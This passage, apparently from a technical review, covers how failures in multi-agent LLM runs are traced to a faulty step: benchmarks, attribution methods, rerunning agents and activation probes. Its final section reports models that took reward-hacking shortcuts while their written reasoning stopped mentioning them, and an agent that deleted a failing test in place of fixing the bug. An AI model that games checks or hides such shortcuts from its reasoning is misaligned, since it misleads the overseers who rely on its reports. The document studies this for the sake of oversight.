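If the definition is applied literally, a harmless step can be blamed for the failure. At step 1, the planner could have prevented the failure by warning the reader not to confuse the workshop with the conference, but leaving out that warning was hardly a mistake. The people who label failed runs therefore have to judge what counts as an error as well as what would have prevented the failure. Because some failures need more than one correction, *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough.

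Researchers score attribution by *step accuracy*, the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the exact step, and *agent accuracy*, the share in which it identifies the right agent. In the hotel example, a method that picked step 2 would identify the right agent but the wrong step.

Agent accuracy can be high even when a method has diagnosed very little. If one agent takes most of the steps, a method can score well by always naming that agent. For this reason, *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does not report agent accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 4B, a small Google model, named the right agent 61 percent of the time on long logs but the right step 7 percent of the time.

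### Scores on Who&When since 2025

The usual test of such diagnosis is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and step. Software assembled the agent teams in 126 of the runs, which average nine steps, and people designed the teams in the other 58, which average 29. When Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025, the highest accuracy they reported was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step.

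The table shows step accuracy for more recent methods. FALAT, AgentScope (by Bi and colleagues), ReCast and SOAP are purpose-built. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe SOAP in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* The last two rows show general-purpose models that Zheng and colleagues asked to identify the faulty step.

| Method | Generated teams | Hand-crafted teams |
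|---|---|---|
| Random step, as measured for ReCast | 16.4 percent | 5.8 percent |
| FALAT (June 2026) | 46.0 percent | 29.1 percent |
| AgentScope (September 2026) | 36.5 percent | 25.9 percent |
| ReCast (October 2026) | 45.4 percent | 33.3 percent |
| SOAP (October 2026) | 47.6 percent | 34.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4 percent | 35.7 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0 percent | 39.3 percent |

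The methods used different underlying models and different subsets of the runs, so small differences between their results mean little. The percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs. If the sets were that size, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 40 to 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra's score of 52.4 percent and about 24 to 58 percent for Opus 4.8's score of 39.3 percent.

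Better general models explain much of the progress. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues had the older GPT-4o check logs one step at a time, it found 21 percent of the faulty steps for generated teams and 14 percent for hand-crafted ones. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, five commercial models found 43 to 52 percent of the faulty steps in the generated runs, while seven small open models found 8 to 22 percent. Zheng and colleagues see no clear benefit from model size, which is true among the small open models.

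Scores also vary widely between benchmarks. ReCast reached 91 percent on Who&When Pro and 84 percent on AFTraj-2K, but only 36 and 27 percent on the two parts of TraceElephant. Jin and colleagues had trained it on other runs from each of the first two benchmarks. Who&When Pro also seems to be easier, since a random guess at the step is right 26 percent of the time. An engineer investigating a new kind of agent would have no labelled failures from that agent, so the TraceElephant scores are probably a better guide to how ReCast would perform.

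### Tracing later errors back to their source

Finding the step that caused a failure is difficult partly because the steps after a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this *downstream contamination*. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, reached an irrelevant page, and then tried repeatedly to recover and failed. A method that scores each step separately is likely to pick one of those attempts as the mistake.

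SOAP corrects for this by passing suspicion backwards. It first feeds the log to an open model and gives each step *i* a score *S*(*i*), which is high when the model's internal representation of the step departs from patterns common in other failed runs. It then uses the model's attention to estimate how strongly each later step *t* draws on step *i*, written *w*(*i*, *t*). The final score is

*S*(*i*) + γ × Σ *w*(*i*, *t*) *S*(*t*) / Σ *w*(*i*, *t*),

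where the sums run over the later steps and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much those steps count.

In the hotel booking, steps 3, 4 and 5 start with scores of 3, 1 and 4, so step 5, the repeated attempt, looks the most suspicious. Suppose step 4 draws only on step 3, while step 5 draws 80 percent on step 3 and 20 percent on step 4. With γ = 0.5, step 3 gains half of (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 4) / 1.8 and rises to about 4.2. Step 4 rises to 3, and step 5 stays at 4 because nothing follows it. The method now picks step 3, the wrong date, because it has the highest score.

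SOAP learns the common patterns without labels for the faulty steps, but it still needs some labelled runs for choosing its settings. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of each benchmark for this.

FALAT approaches the same problem by reasoning about the text. It first uses the instructions, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer to work out how the task should have gone. It leaves out the intermediate steps at this stage because an agent's log can be internally consistent and still rest on a false assumption, as the booker's did. It then looks for steps that depart from the expected course, or whose reasoning, action and result do not fit together.

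Next, FALAT labels how the suspicious steps are related. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. FALAT drops a candidate if a later step corrected the mistake or nothing used its output. It keeps up to three candidates, assesses whether fixing each one would have produced the right answer, chooses one, and then rechecks the steps around it. FALAT's advantage over an earlier method, CHIEF, was larger on the long logs. With the same underlying models, CHIEF scored 37.3 percent on generated teams and 17.0 percent on hand-crafted ones.

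Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about what to blame. Bi and colleagues found that many of AgentScope's answers, when it ran on GPT-5.1, identified a later step in the same chain of events, such as the agent submitting its answer. Who&When usually marks the first mistake, while AgentScope picks the failure that best explains the bad outcome. An engineer might reasonably prefer to blame the booker for never confirming the date, because adding a confirmation would also catch other errors.

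Bi and colleagues also counted predicted steps as correct if they fell within three steps of the marked step. With GPT-4o and the task's correct answer, this raised AgentScope's score from 32 to 78 percent on the generated runs. But those runs average nine steps, so a margin of three on either side covers most of a typical log. On the longer hand-crafted runs, the score rose only from 26 to 34 percent.

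### Checking each step against written rules

AgentScope turns the log into a graph of steps, recording the purpose, reasoning, action and result of each, and then checks for ten kinds of failure instead of asking a model to judge the whole log at once. One check asks a language model whether the next action fits a step's stated purpose. An agent that says it will verify a date and then books a room fails this check. Other checks look for ignored instructions, pointless repetition and stopping too early. A final stage picks one of the failures found.

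AgentScope's method resembles the rule checks people wrote for the Tug-of-War search trees, except that a language model decides whether many of the rules hold. Those decisions can be wrong, and they take time. AgentScope needed about 25 seconds to check a four-step log and 750 seconds to check one with 120 steps.

To test AgentScope on failures with a known cause, Bi and colleagues planted errors in successful runs, producing 303 failed runs called AgentErrata. When not given the correct answer to the task, AgentScope found the step with the planted error in 30 to 35 percent of these runs and named the type of failure in 44 to 46 percent. GPT-5.1 found the step in less than 4 percent when asked directly, although it did much better on Who&When.

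Some rules are precise enough for ordinary software to check. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowFixer, a tool for workflows that people assemble from ready-made blocks. A language model reads what each block is meant to do and writes tests of its output. For a block that generates a travel itinerary, the tests might require that the itinerary exists, that the block ran after the one that gathers travel information, and that the total cost is within the user's budget. FlowFixer treats blocks that fail many of their tests as likely sources of the failure, and gives extra weight to early blocks because their errors can spread further.

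AgentRx, a diagnostic tool for language-model agents, also relies on checked constraints. It generates constraints for a run, checks them step by step and records each violation with its evidence. A language model then uses that record to choose the critical step. An engineer can use the record to see why the tool chose that step and to dispute a particular check.

All such tools depend on a person or model writing the right rule. In the hotel example, a rule that the booking date must match the date the reader supplied would miss the error. A rule that the booking date must match the conference date on the event page would catch the error at the right place, but whoever writes that rule has to anticipate this kind of confusion.

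FlowFixer also uses its diagnosis to choose a repair, such as a clearer prompt or an extra validation block, and then reruns the workflow. It repaired 71.3 percent of the failures Ma and colleagues collected, at least 11.9 percentage points more than the other methods they tried. This suggests the diagnoses are useful, but a repair can succeed for the wrong reason, as the uncertainty penalties did in offline reinforcement learning. For example, a validation block might catch a bad date whichever agent introduced it.

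### Correcting a step and running the agent again

A decisive error is one whose correction would rescue the task, so the most direct way to test a suspected error is to correct it and see whether the task succeeds. DoVer, a debugging method for teams of agents, does this by editing the intermediate state at the suspected point, for instance by changing a message or plan, and letting the team continue. For the hotel booking, it might change the reader's message from 11 June to 12 June and check whether the booker now reserves the right night.

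Rerunning the agents with the message corrected gives better evidence than a judgement based on the log, because a convincing explanation can be wrong about what the agents would have done. If the booker still reserves a room for 11 June after receiving the correct date, the reader's message can't be the whole explanation.

But an agent may behave differently each time it runs, so one successful rerun could be luck. The investigator needs several reruns with the edit and several without it.

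Rerunning agents also requires restoring their surroundings. An investigator can reset a copy of a code repository, but can't unsend an email or be sure that a hotel still has the same rooms available. Huo and colleagues note that reproducing a failure requires controlling or recording the random parts of a run, and that current testing software offers limited support for this.

### Reading the faulty step from a model's activations

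Zheng and colleagues asked whether models that fail to name the faulty step nevertheless contain information about it. They gave seven small open models the logs from Who&When and recorded the models' activations at the end of each step. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, which multiplies the activations *x* by learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

The probe's answer is the step with the highest score. On the generated runs, probes of Qwen 7B found the faulty step 47.6 percent of the time, while the best of three ways of prompting the same model found it 14.3 percent of the time. On the hand-crafted runs, the figures were 28.6 and 7.1 percent. Zheng and colleagues found similar differences in the other six models and call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

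The evidence doesn't fully support that name. The probes were trained on other Who&When runs with the faulty step marked, whereas the prompted models received no such training. A probe could therefore learn what faulty steps in this benchmark tend to look like, even if the model had not identified the error in a particular run.

A second experiment gives somewhat stronger support. Zheng and colleagues found parts of each model whose attention often focused on the faulty step, and other parts that strongly influenced its answer. They then used the first group to push the second towards the step receiving the most attention. Qwen 7B's own answers rose to 30.2 percent correct on the generated runs. On the hand-crafted runs they rose only from 7.1 to 10.7 percent, probably one extra correct answer. The method again needed marked runs, this time to choose which parts of the model to connect.

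These activations come from the model investigating the failure, not the agents that failed, so the study doesn't show that an agent had any internal sign of its mistake when it made it. An investigator with access to the agent's model could look for such a sign, as Ahmed and colleagues did with robot policies, but many commercial agents run on models whose activations outsiders can't see.

### What a logged forecast could add

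FALAT and FlowFixer construct an expectation after the failure and compare the log with it. An agent with an explicit world model, such as the web agent WebDreamer, can record its expectation before it acts. Meta's 2025 Code World Model learned to predict how a line of code changes a program's variables by training on recordings of running Python programs.

Such forecasts would help most when a tool or website does something the agent did not expect. Suppose the booker has the right date and forecasts that clicking "Continue" will open a payment page for 12 June. The website instead resets the date to 11 June, and the booker pays without noticing. The forecast and the page disagree at the step where the booking went wrong, which makes the error easier to find than in an ordinary log, where the reset might be one line among hundreds.

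In the original hotel failure, by contrast, the booker would forecast a confirmation for 11 June and receive one. The forecast would come true and the task would still fail, as with the robot that misread a door sign. FALAT's kind of expectation suits this case better because it comes from the task instead of from the agent's beliefs. Ideally, an investigator would have both the agent's forecasts and expectations based on the task, since they reveal different mistakes.

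Who&When doesn't measure how much logged forecasts improve attribution, because every method reads the same finished logs. To measure this, researchers could collect failed runs from an agent that records its forecasts, then give an investigator the complete logs in some cases and logs with the forecasts deleted in others. Because the agent's behaviour would be the same in both versions, any difference in accuracy would come from the forecasts. Comparing the failures of agents with and without a world model would be a less controlled test, since the two agents would probably fail in different ways.

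The benefit could be modest. Ordinary logs already contain partial forecasts, such as the stated purposes that AgentScope compares with actions. Extra information also doesn't always help automated investigators. Bi and colleagues gave them the correct answer to the task the agents had failed. GPT-4o's step accuracy when checking one step at a time rose from 15 to 23 percent on the generated runs, but AgentScope's accuracy with the same model fell from 30 to 28 percent on AgentErrata. As with robots' written plans, a forecast explains an action only if it influenced that action.

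### Reasoning that stops mentioning the shortcut

An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what an investigator is looking for, and training can cause this. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to its written reasoning.

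Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

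If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. An investigator relying on the reasoning would have missed about 11 of the original 100 and 46 of the later 126. The number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so someone who counted only mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Misleading reasoning can also develop when training doesn't penalise discussing shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to exploit their training tasks. When the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour, the models still exploited the tasks but wrote reasoning about genuinely solving them. The original models would presumably have written that kind of reasoning, so the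 penalty may have helped preserve it even after the models' actions changed.

Recorded actions are more reliable than written reasoning, provided software outside the model logs them. If a coding agent's reasoning describes fixing a bug but the log shows that it deleted the failing test instead, an investigator can tell that the bug was not fixed. The investigator will find it harder to tell whether the agent misunderstood the request or was trying to pass the tests without fixing the bug. An honest account of the agent's reasoning could have settled that, but a logged forecast might not, because in either case the agent could correctly predict that the remaining tests would pass.
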